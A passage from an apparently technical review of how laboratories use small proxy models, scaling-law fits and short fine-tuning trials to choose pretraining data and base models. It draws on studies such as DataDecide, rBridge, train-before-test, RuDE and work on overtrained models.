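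L_A = 0.6 + 0.50 × C^(−0.05)

L_B = 0.6 + 0.60 × C^(−0.07)

Mixture A has the lower loss at proxy size, but B's loss falls faster with scale. The curves meet where 0.50 × C^(−0.05) = 0.60 × C^(−0.07), which gives C^0.02 = 1.2 and C = 1.2^50, or about 9,100.

| Compute | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | 1.200 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 1.035 |
| 9,100 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| 40,000 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
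| 1,000,000 | 0.851 | 0.828 |

A laboratory that used a 150-million-parameter proxy to choose for a 30-billion-parameter target, with 40,000 times the compute, would choose A, although B would have been better. The mistake would matter little, because the target is just past the scale where the two loss curves cross, and the losses there differ by less than 0.01.

Fitting a curve to several small runs could predict the crossing, but a small change in an exponent moves it greatly. The curves would cross at about 440 times the proxy's compute if B's exponent were 0.08 instead of 0.07, and at about 83 million times if it were 0.06.

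*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes an additive law in which the mixture changes only the constant E, so the gap between two mixtures is the same at every size and their order never changes. It also describes laws in which the best mixture depends on scale. RegMix, a popular method that trains many tiny models on different mixtures and fits a regression to their losses, assumes that the order mostly holds at larger scale.

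The ranking of candidates can reverse as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models on each version for many passes. The unfiltered sample gave the worst loss with little compute and the best loss with the most compute. Larger models reached the crossing point earlier. At 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of overtaking four of the five filtered versions, so a laboratory that tested filters only at that size would have had no warning that the ranking would reverse.

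This is presumably partly because a strict filter leaves so little text that a long run has to repeat it many times, while Common Crawl as a whole is much larger. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on text from a standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations, over 10,000 times the number used to train most of the 2026 Claude models.

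For ordinary runs, the evidence is mixed. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best filtering rate changes predictably with scale, even before any text repeats. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds no clear trend after allowing for noise, and suggests that the first paper's result depends on extrapolation.

### DataDecide

Magnusson and colleagues built their DataDecide suite to measure how often the ranking of candidates in small runs holds at larger scale. Their 25 corpora come from a few public sources, including C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline. Some leave out code or Reddit posts, some apply stricter quality filters, and three mix Dolma and DCLM-Baseline in different proportions. Many are therefore similar to each other, as are the candidates a laboratory usually has to choose between.

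The team trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million parameters and 0.4 billion tokens to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. It ran each combination of size and corpus from three random starting points, though it stopped most of the smaller repeats early. This produced 1,050 models and used about 820,000 GPU-hours. The team tested every model on the ten multiple-choice tests of OLMES in the cloze format. It ranked the corpora by the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy over the ten tests and three runs, and treated this ranking as the true order. The averaging matters because, on most tests, scores for some corpora had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between runs.

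The 150-million-parameter models predicted the winner in about 80% of the 300 pairs formed from 25 corpora, using about 2% of the target model's compute for each corpus. This share of correct predictions, called decision accuracy, rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. A laboratory that ranks corpora by benchmark accuracy needs more than a tenth of the target's compute to pass 85%, which corresponds to a proxy of between 300 and 530 million parameters. A partly trained model predicted as well as a smaller, fully trained one that had used the same compute, so a laboratory can stop a proxy early without wasting the compute already used.

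A proxy with high decision accuracy can still pick a bad corpus. A ranking that put the worst of the 25 corpora first and the rest in the right order would get only 24 pairs wrong and score 92%. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, reanalysed the published results and found that, for all ten model sizes up to 150 million parameters, decision accuracy alone could not guarantee a choice within one point of the best corpus. This is a worst-case result, and a real proxy is unlikely to err this badly.

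### One size or several?

A fitted curve can predict that one corpus will overtake another at larger scale, which a ranking at one size can't do. Magnusson and colleagues therefore tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to each corpus. Their standard version is the two-step method of Bhagia and colleagues with a simpler formula for the loss, A/C^α + E. They fitted it to many combinations of at least three model sizes, and counted the compute used to train all the models in each combination.

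None of the eight methods made better decisions than ranking models of a single size with the same compute. Even when fitted to every size below 1 billion parameters, the best version missed the target accuracies by 2.6 points on average and the standard one by 3.1. Errors of that size can easily reverse the ranking of two similar corpora. Two versions that predicted accuracy directly from scale missed by 17 and 42 points, and one with separate terms for parameters and tokens missed by 65. Every model in the suite was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the fit could not separate the effect of more parameters from that of more text, which probably explains the 65-point error. The eight did not include Krajewski and colleagues' simpler direct formula, which has two constants.

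Fitting a curve also requires training three or more models per corpus. It is worth the cost only if it picks better than one larger proxy, which a laboratory could train for the same money and which would be closer in size to the target model. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the success of single-size ranking that crossings between the corpora's curves cause relatively few errors. The curves they observed crossed often, but many of those crossings may be noise between corpora of nearly equal quality.

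### Which tests are predictable?

The compute needed for a usable prediction depends heavily on the test. ARC Easy needed only a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, and MMLU also needed little. On HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande, the proxies were of little use until they reached a certain amount of compute, after which predictions improved steadily, though SocialIQA remained hard to predict at every size. On BoolQ, predictions beat chance only when they came from partly trained copies of the target models.

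Scoring the proxies by the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy greatly reduced the compute that several of these tests needed. MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the programming tests MBPP and HumanEval passed 80% decision accuracy with about 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly what a proxy with 10 million parameters uses. But when a proxy uses more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy tends to predict better, and the answer probability sometimes predicts worse than it did at smaller sizes.

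On the programming tests, the team still scored the large models by the share of problems they solved, so the small models' probabilities predicted which large model would solve more problems. On the two mathematics tests, decision accuracy under that scoring stayed near chance with every measure of the small models. It passed 80% only when the team also scored the large models by answer probability. The near-chance accuracy may be because the large models, with 1 billion parameters, solve so few of these problems that their ranking is mostly noise.

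### Measuring how well a proxy follows an expert

A benchmark's reference answer is often short or oddly formatted, so even the probability that a tiny proxy model gives it may reveal little about that model. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, replaced the reference answer with a solution written by a frontier model. Their method, rBridge, measures the proxy's loss on each token of the solution and gives more weight to tokens that the frontier model gave higher probability. The two models may split text into tokens differently, so rBridge calculates the weights by averaging the frontier model's probabilities over the letters in each proxy token.

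rBridge was tested on the 25 corpora with proxies of 4 to 98 million parameters, using ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. It reached a decision accuracy of 80.8%, and older measures needed 100 to 733 times as much compute to match it. The proxy that used the least compute had 3.7 million parameters and was trained on 87 million tokens. At that size, benchmark accuracy predicted no better than chance, while rBridge did up to 27% better.

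In May 2026, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, improved on this without needing the expert's probabilities. The expert can therefore be a person or a closed model that reveals only its text. The proxy reads the expert's solution once and, at each position, assigns probabilities to all possible next tokens. From these the researchers compute ten basic measures, such as the loss, the rank of the expert's token among the proxy's guesses, and whether it is among the top five. They average each measure over the solution in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to common tokens, to rare ones or to those where the proxy is unsure. This gives 80 metrics of the form

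Φ = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

where mₜ is the basic measure at token t and wₜ is its weight. The researchers reverse the sign where necessary so that higher is always better, and use only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution.

The best metric for ranking the corpora was top-5 accuracy weighted by how common each token is. Suppose a solution has four tokens with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the proxy's top five guesses include the correct token every time except the third. The proxy scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. This lets a model with 4 million parameters earn partial credit on problems it cannot solve.

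Patel and colleagues used solutions written by Llama 3.3 70B and compared their metrics with rBridge and with the proxies' average accuracy on the ten OLMES tests. Their best metric reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Average accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well, and rBridge was worse at almost every budget where the researchers could compare the two. Training a 4-million-parameter proxy on all 25 corpora would take about 0.03% of the compute of one target run.

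These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best of 80 metrics after seeing how well each one ranked these same corpora. The paper's experiment on ranking 18 reasoning models shows roughly how much such hindsight can help. The best single metric had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the true order when the researchers chose it using all the results, but 0.54 when they chose it using other tests and a sample of the models. In that experiment, the best single metric gave more weight to rare tokens, the opposite of what worked for the tiny proxies. A laboratory with new corpora would have to choose a metric beforehand, and nobody has yet tested the metric that ranked these corpora best on a new set.

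### Can the proxy's settings change the winner?

In DataDecide, all models of one size had the same learning rate and batch size, whatever their data. However, the best settings depend on the data, and a laboratory tunes them for its final run. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that corpora should be compared using the best settings for each.

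One experiment compared the DCLM-Baseline dataset with a version that had more repetitive text removed, using a 125-million-parameter model and two similar, commonly used learning rates. The original did better on both loss and the average of five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the filtered version did better on both at the slightly higher rate.

The ranking of two training corpora can depend on the learning rate, as a simplified view of a single training step shows. The step changes the validation loss by about −ηa + η²b/2, where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training data move the model in a direction that lowers the validation loss, and b measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in the direction of the step. Suppose corpus 1 has a = 1.0 and b = 8, and corpus 2 has a = 0.9 and b = 4. At η = 0.01, corpus 1 lowers the loss by 0.0096 and corpus 2 by 0.0088. At η =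 0.1, corpus 1 lowers it by 0.06 and corpus 2 by 0.07, so the order reverses.

With a very small learning rate, the first term dominates and the order should be stable. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained proxies with 70 to 125 million parameters on 23 corpora and compared them with targets of 774 million and 1 billion parameters. They tuned each target's learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) separately for each corpus. The project took more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies and the 774-million-parameter target was below 0.75, and choosing the corpus that the proxies ranked first could increase validation loss by more than 0.25. Rates below 10⁻⁴ raised the correlation above 0.92, and the researchers recommend 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶.

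The proxies' other settings mattered much less. With small learning rates, the correlation stayed above 0.90 for batch sizes from 32 to 256 and across a thousandfold range of weight decay. In a smaller test with 14 corpora, it stayed above 0.85 when the proxies were trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter.

A model trained this way learns very little, though. According to Wang and colleagues, its loss mainly reflects how similar the training data are to the validation text. If that text is unlike the work the finished model will do, the ranking may be stable but wrong for the laboratory's purposes. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports a pilot study in which the order of several mixtures hardly changed between models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters on any one validation set, but varied greatly from one set to another.

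Repeated text can also change which candidate wins. Suppose a laboratory has 1 billion tokens of excellent text and wants it to make up 20% of a 100-billion-token run. That run will repeat the text 20 times, but a 5-billion-token proxy run at the same share will use it only once. The proxy will therefore overstate the benefit of giving the text such a large share. The laboratory can correct this by limiting the proxy to 50 million tokens of the excellent text, so that the proxy also repeats it 20 times.

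Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested this correction by mixing about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with ordinary web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the estimate of the best share of web text from a run with a sixteenth of the target's tokens was off by 85 percentage points. Matching the repetition reduced the error to 10 points. Extrapolating from two uncorrected runs of different lengths gave an error of 9 points but used 19% of the target's tokens. For a model with 30 million parameters, however, the correction raised the error of the single short run from 25 to 55 points. Zhou and colleagues shortened the training without shrinking the model, so they did not test whether the correction works when the proxy is also smaller.

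### The missing large targets

Most of these results come from targets of about 1 billion parameters. The largest DataDecide models each took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, while the main pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 1,500 times as many. The experiments cover even wider gaps in compute, since the 4-million-parameter proxies used about 80,000 times less than their targets. But nobody has trained 25 models at Olmo 3's scale to test whether the ranking still holds there, or whether it holds for abilities that 1-billion-parameter models lack. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), tiny proxies tend to become inaccurate for harder tasks such as mathematics and code, and many developers instead use medium-sized proxies with more training text.

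Koh and colleagues tested larger targets and found that the scores of a 1-billion-parameter proxy closely tracked the benchmark results of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. However, they compared checkpoints trained on different amounts of the same text, so the experiment shows that a proxy can follow progress during training but does not test whether it can choose between corpora. Their one comparison across data sets at 7 billion parameters included only two data sets.

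The targets in DataDecide are also base models, scored on multiple-choice questions without post-training. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned their 13-billion-parameter checkpoints for one pass over a set of examples, and rBridge still tracked the results better than six other measures on four benchmarks. But all the checkpoints were trained on one corpus, so the test could not show whether fine-tuning changes which corpus is best.

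## What does a base model reveal about its performance after supervised fine-tuning?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers used small base models to predict the ranking of larger base models. To predict which candidate base model will be best after SFT, a laboratory can look for a more predictive measurement of the base models, or fine-tune each candidate briefly and compare the results.

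### Fifty models of the same size

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, trained 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, varying the training objective, learning rate and data. They then fine-tuned each version on three groups of tasks: commonsense questions, questions that come with a retrieved document, and closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of models, they checked whether a measurement of the two base models predicted which would do better after supervised fine-tuning.

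| Measurement of the base model | Commonsense | With documents | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on hidden passages | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Few-shot, commonsense | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Few-shot, with documents | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Few-shot, closed-book | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |
| Trained combination of all five | 75.3% | 72.7% | 75.3% |

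Choosing the base model with the lower perplexity was worse than guessing at predicting which of two models would do better after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Testing the base models on the same task didn't always help either. Few-shot scores on closed-book questions predicted which model would do better on closed-book questions after SFT in only 47% of pairs.

The training objectives account for part of the reversal. Some models were trained to predict the next token, others to restore short passages removed from a text, and others on a mixture of the two tasks. Restoring passages seems to prepare a model well for fine-tuning on these tasks, but it gives less practice in predicting the next token, which ordinary perplexity measures. Among the seven models with the highest learning rate, the one trained only on next-token prediction had the best perplexity but the lowest commonsense score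 after SFT (70.9), while the one trained only on restoring passages had the worst perplexity but the highest score (75.4).

The learning rate had a similar effect. For all seven objectives, the models trained at the highest rate had worse perplexity than those trained at the lowest, but scored better after SFT on all three groups of tasks.

Nearly all laboratories train on next-token prediction, so the pairs that differ only in data are closer to the choices laboratories make. The published scores include two sets of six models that differ only in data. On commonsense, the model with lower perplexity scored better after SFT in 11 of the 29 pairs whose perplexities differed. This is weak evidence, because the scores within each set lie within 2.4 points of each other. The test text may also have contributed to the result. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on the Pile, which mixes web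 pages with code, books and scientific papers. This puts models trained only on web pages at a disadvantage.

Much of the success of the few-shot test with documents also comes from differences in learning rate. Twelve of the 50 models scored above 42 on it, and none of the others scored above 39.1. Those twelve are the models that had one of the two highest learning rates and did not train on next-token prediction alone. They almost always did better than the other 38 after SFT on questions with documents, so the test correctly ranks nearly all of the 456 pairs that include one model from each group. Its accuracy on the remaining 769 pairs works out to about 64%. A laboratory that has already chosen a learning rate should expect accuracy closer to 64%.

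The researchers also trained a classifier to combine the five measurements. Its inputs for each pair of models were both models' values on each measurement, plus the difference and product of those values, for 20 numbers in all. They trained it on pairs from 30 models and tested it on pairs from the other 20. On those test pairs, the few-shot test with documents was 69%, 72% and 68% accurate on the three groups of tasks. The classifier was about 7 points more accurate on two of the groups and no better on the third. A classifier trained on one group did almost as well on the others. But a laboratory would first have to fine-tune about 30 models to train it.

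The classifier was more accurate when the two models' performance differed more after SFT. Its accuracy was near 50% for the fifth of pairs with the smallest gap and about 90% for the fifth with the largest. The best model for each task was always among its top seven or eight, so the classifier could at least shorten a list of candidates.

A few entries in the published results look faulty. One model has a closed-book score of 0.15 after SFT, while all the others score between 34 and 40. Two pairs of models also have identical scores on everything. These entries affect too few pairs to change the main findings.

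### Sixty-one models of many sizes

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that perplexity predicts results after fine-tuning quite well. They used 61 public models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. In a procedure they call train-before-test, they fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then tested each one on the same benchmark.

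Giving every model the same fine-tuning before testing should remove most of the advantage that some models gain from training on text that resembles benchmark questions. Without fine-tuning, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, which means that they ordered about 76% of pairs of models the same way. With fine-tuning, tau rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs. The rankings became more alike for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had been the biggest outlier, and its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

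To measure perplexity, the researchers collected Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and posts from a question-and-answer site, all written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. They measured it in bits per byte and left out the Gemma models, for which their software gave unreliable values. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning on 89% of pairs (a tau of 0.78). For models that their developers had already instruction-tuned, tau was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores but make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity understates how good these models are. The same problem may affect base models whose developers add many questions and answers late in pre-training.

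The two studies differ most in how much their models vary in scale. Zhang and colleagues' largest model has 200 times as many parameters as their smallest, and pre-training compute spans several orders of magnitude. In a principal component analysis of all their scores after fine-tuning, a single component, which rose with pre-training compute, explained 86% of the variation. The scores were therefore easy to predict from perplexity, since this mostly required telling large, well-trained models from small ones. Zeng and colleagues compared models of one size trained on the same number of tokens, so differences in scale could not help prediction.

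Perplexity is better at predicting which of two models will score higher after SFT when the models being compared vary more in general strength. Suppose that a model's score after SFT is the sum of its general strength, which perplexity ranks perfectly, and its suitability for fine-tuning, which perplexity misses completely. The two are independent and normally distributed, and suitability for fine-tuning has a standard deviation of 2 points. If general strength has a standard deviation of 10 points, as it might across models of many sizes, the model with lower perplexity scores higher after SFT in 94% of pairs. If the standard deviation is only 0.5 points, as it might be among candidates for one run, this happens in 58% of pairs.

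This would explain why perplexity loses most of its predictive value among similar models, but not why it would predict worse than chance. That can happen only if whatever makes a model more suitable for fine-tuning also makes its perplexity worse, as the unusual objectives and high learning rates did in the 1-billion-parameter models.

When a laboratory chooses between candidates for one run, the candidates are more like the 50 models, because they have the same size and similar data. If they also share an objective and a well-tuned learning rate, perplexity is probably less misleading than it was for the 50 models, though it may still be a weak predictor of performance after fine-tuning. Perplexity is more useful for checking whether a new generation of models is a better starting point than the last.

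Train-before-test can be used to compare candidate models, and it takes less compute than full post-training. The researchers updated only a small set of added parameters, used at most 50,000 training examples per benchmark, and tried three learning rates. Because rankings from different benchmarks agree so well, a laboratory might need only a few benchmarks. But the method only works with benchmarks that have training questions, which many newer ones lack. Fine-tuning on a single task is also quite different from the broad SFT that turns a base model into an assistant.

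### Comparing a better answer with a worse one

A base model may know what a good answer looks like and still be unable to write one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, therefore have the model compare two finished answers. Their method, RuDE, scores a base model θ on a task T as

S(θ, T) = E[ 𝟙( ℓ(y⁺ | x) > ℓ(y⁻ | x) ) ]

x is the user's request, y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ is the worse one. ℓ is the log-probability that the model assigns to an answer, and 𝟙 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over all pairs, so the score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the better answer a higher probability. For example, a model that assigns log-probabilities of −310 to y⁺ and −318 to y⁻ scores 1 on that pair, while a model that assigns −295 to y⁺ and −290 to y⁻ scores 0, even though it assigns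 both answers higher probabilities.

The pairs come from four existing collections of requests, which cover medicine, law and finance, complicated instructions, and creative writing. Each request has a list of criteria that a good answer must meet. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes the better answer, which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks and sends back for correction until it meets every criterion. Gemini then writes a worse answer that breaks a chosen number of criteria, from one to five, and meets the rest. The two answers must be about the same length, because longer texts have lower probabilities. The full set has 28,683 pairs. In a sample of 100, people agreed with the labels 92% of the time.

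The better answer is harder to pick when the worse one breaks fewer criteria. On complicated instructions, the base model of DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the better answer in 93.1% of pairs when the worse one broke five criteria, but in 70.1% when it broke one.

Li and colleagues tested 16 public base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They compared each model's RuDE score with how well the developer's own instruction-tuned version did on the original, open-ended tasks. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of results follow a straight line, was above 0.9. Base models' scores on MMLU and similar knowledge tests were much less closely related to the medical results.

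The high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because these models differ so much in size and age. Almost any reasonable measure of ability would correctly rank Qwen2.5-7B, which has an average RuDE score of 41.4, below DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 78.8. RuDE did clearly better than the knowledge tests on the same models, so it measures more than size. But the correlation may also partly reflect differences between developers, because each used its own post-training, and a company that is good at pre-training is often good at post-training too.

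RuDE is less useful for comparing models with similar scores. Five of the 16 models have average scores between 60.9 and 62.0, and differences that small could easily come from the choice of questions. Similarly, BOSE ranked public Llama models much more accurately than it ranked one company's checkpoints. RuDE still needs to be tested on several candidates of the same size with identical post-training.

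The scores also seem to reflect how well a model handles the test format. The prompt gives two solved examples, then both answers, labelled A and B. Random guessing would score 50%, but Gemma 3 4B scored 37.9% on law and finance, even with five broken criteria. It may often have failed to give a usable choice, or it may have preferred the worse answers for some superficial reason.

The researchers also ran a small check with RL, training three Qwen base models on medical questions for 200 steps. The models' final ranking matched their ranking by RuDE score, with the newer 4-billion-parameter model ahead of the older 7-billion-parameter one. But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a random prediction would be right one time in six.

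### Short fine-tuning trials

The most direct way to learn how a base model responds to fine-tuning is to fine-tune it a little. *No Second Run* describes how the team behind the model 801-30B did this throughout its main training run. The team fine-tuned each selected checkpoint on the same 6.33 billion tokens of examples, then ran benchmarks meant for finished models. Mathematics, science and code each made up just under a third of the examples, and instruction following made up the rest. To check this data set, the team used it to fine-tune the base model of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. The resulting model beat Alibaba's own finished version on 10 of 13 benchmarks.

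One pass over these examples takes about 0.05% as many tokens as the pre-training run. The team tested 23 checkpoints, 13 with two passes and 10 with one, so the trials together used about 2% as many tokens as pre-training.

The trials showed progress that did not appear in the base scores. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, the average base score stayed close to 65, and someone watching it might have stopped the run, but the average after SFT rose from 70.5 to 72.9. Similarly, between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the base score slipped from 61.0 to 60.8 while the score after SFT rose from 65.3 to 66.8.

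The rank correlation between the checkpoints' base scores and their scores after SFT was 0.80 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for the 10 later ones. In the earlier group, the checkpoint with the best base score ranked third after SFT, and the one with the sixth-best base score ranked first.

However, preferring later checkpoints would have worked better than either figure suggests. In the published scores, the rank correlation between a checkpoint's training step and its score after SFT is about 0.96 in both groups. A laboratory can therefore choose the last checkpoint of a healthy run without these trials. The trials are more useful for deciding whether to continue training, since they show whether extra tokens are still improving the fine-tuned model.

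Two weaknesses make the comparison less certain. First, the team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point between neighbours could be chance. The base scores of the 10 later checkpoints all lie between 64.05 and 65.26, so a little noise is enough to change their order. Second, the average before SFT covers 22 benchmarks, while the average after SFT covers a different set of 13, which may contain harder questions that left room to improve. Running the same questions before and after SFT would separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the questions, to the extent that a base model can answer them.

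The report also compares different developers' base models after identical SFT. The first two columns each average 13 benchmarks, though again not the same 13. The last column averages five tests covering long documents, factual memory and learning from new material in the prompt.

| Base model | Before SFT | After SFT | Five special tests, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.67 | 83.76 | 20.54 |
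| 801-30B | 73.13 | 81.34 | 28.70 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 73.07 | 79.88 | 10.54 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 68.49 | 78.82 | 13.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.16 | 78.27 | 11.36 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 55.73 | 63.48 | 10.72 |

The six models ranked in the same order by base score as they did on the general benchmarks after SFT. This fits the earlier studies, since these models differ far more than neighbouring checkpoints do. SFT narrowed most of the gaps between them; Nemotron 3 Nano, for example, started 8.2 points behind Qwen3.5 and ended 4.9 behind. But on the five special tests, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning fell from third place to last, so a general base score can't show how a model will do on abilities it doesn't cover.

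The 801-30B team chose the SFT data while developing its own model, so the data may suit that model better than the others. Repeating the comparison with a second, independent SFT dataset would show how much the models' ranking depends on the choice of data.

A trial run of post-training can also help predict the outcome of different post-training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports that an existing post-trained checkpoint is a better guide to which problems a new RL run will fix than any measurement of the base model alone.

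### How fast a model learns

A single short trial can favour a model that starts well but soon stops improving. *No Second Run* therefore also measures what it calls learning aptitude. The team fine-tunes two base models on the same examples for one kind of task, tests them at several points along the way, and fits a straight line to each model's scores:

s(N) = b + k · log₁₀(N / N₀)

N is the number of fine-tuning steps and N₀ is the number at the first test. The constant b is the score at that first test according to the line, and k is the number of points gained each time the amount of fine-tuning grows tenfold. Solving for N gives the number of steps needed to reach a target score s*:

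N* = N₀ · 10^((s* − b) / k)

The team tried this on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. After 55 steps, 801-30B scored 31.32 and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.04. But 801-30B gained 8.62 points per tenfold increase in steps, while Qwen3 gained only 3.33. If we use the scores at step 55 as estimates of b, the formula gives these numbers of steps.

| Target score | 801-30B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
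|---|---|---|
| 45 | about 2,100 | about 1,700 |
| 48 | about 4,700 | about 13,500 |

Which model needs less fine-tuning depends on the target. Qwen3 reaches 45 in slightly fewer steps, but 801-30B reaches 48 in about a third as many steps as Qwen3. A laboratory should therefore give more weight to k if it plans a lot of post-training, and to b if it plans only a little.

These forecasts are sensitive to b and k. On the estimates above, 801-30B would overtake Qwen3 after about 2,450 steps, but in the experiment it was ahead at every shared test from step 697 and ended with 48.65 against 46.26 at step 3,485. The first score for 801-30B was evidently below the line that fits its later scores. The line must also stop fitting at some point, because no score can exceed 100.

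On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software-engineering tasks, a straight line fits Qwen3's scores rather poorly, because they were zero at the first three tests and only then started to climb. Qwen3 reached only 8.76 after 1,922 steps, when 801-30B had 43.37. This gap is also little evidence of a difference in general ability to learn. The pre-training data of 801-30B included over 100 billion tokens of AI agents solving software tasks, so part of its apparent aptitude comes from earlier training on such tasks.

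For its third measurement, which needs no fine-tuning, the team tests each checkpoint in several formats, such as with and without solved examples, and keeps the best score on each benchmark. On HumanEval, the highest-scoring format changed during pre-training, so using a single format throughout would sometimes have understated the model's ability. As in the Oslo study, taking the best of several scores inflates the result, but this has little effect on comparisons between checkpoints as long as each gets the same number of attempts.

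### When longer pre-training makes fine-tuning harder

A base model can keep improving during pre-training and yet perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier 1-billion-parameter model from the developers of Olmo 3. The base model improved steadily throughout its 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. But after instruction tuning, the final checkpoint was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% worse on ARC. The final checkpoint was roughly as good as one that had seen half as much text. The researchers tuned the SFT learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to be the cause.

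The proposed explanation for the effect is that models grow more sensitive to parameter changes as pre-training continues. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, which damages some of what the model learned in pre-training, and a change of a given size does more damage after longer pre-training. At first the base model improves faster than the damage grows, but later the damage can grow faster.

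| Pre-training tokens | Loss before SFT | Damage from SFT | Loss after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2.60 | 0.04 | 2.64 |
| 2 trillion | 2.52 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| 3 trillion | 2.48 | 0.13 | 2.61 |

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters raised the loss more in models with longer pre-training, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. When the noise or fine-tuning changed the parameters enough, the resulting loss first fell and then rose as pre-training grew longer. Smaller changes delay the turning point but limit what the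 model can learn from fine-tuning.

The number of tokens beyond which pre-training does harm therefore depends on how strongly post-training will change the model, and most runs may end before reaching it. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, by which point it had seen about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. The scores of 801-30B after SFT were also still rising at 11.5 trillion tokens, or about 380 per parameter. Small models with very long training, such as SmolLM3 with about 3,700 tokens per parameter, seem most at risk.

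Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch for *EvoLM* and found that extra pre-training mostly stops helping after a point. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on between 20 and 320 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematics, and then applied SFT on mathematics problems. They scored each model on its most common answer in 16 attempts. Accuracy on mathematics rose from about 8% with 20 billion tokens of general text to 14% with 80 billion, but only to 16% with 320 billion. On other kinds of reasoning, some scores fell slightly after 160 billion tokens. The researchers estimate that the benefit levels off at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Adding RL after SFT did not change this.

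Larger models did not always perform better after SFT. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion tokens scored 13.2% on mathematics, while a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens, with about the same compute, scored 16.1%. When trained on 160 billion tokens, the larger model scored 26.4%, an advantage that trials stopping at 80 billion tokens would not have shown.

The mathematics stage shows that a general evaluation of a base model can be misleading about its performance after SFT. The more mathematics text a model was trained on, the lower its average score on six tests of common sense and elementary science. But after SFT, models that had gone through this stage solved up to 21% of GSM8K problems, compared with only 6% for a model that had not. The best result came from mixing 8 billion tokens of general text into the stage's 50 billion, which also limited the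 losses on the six tests.

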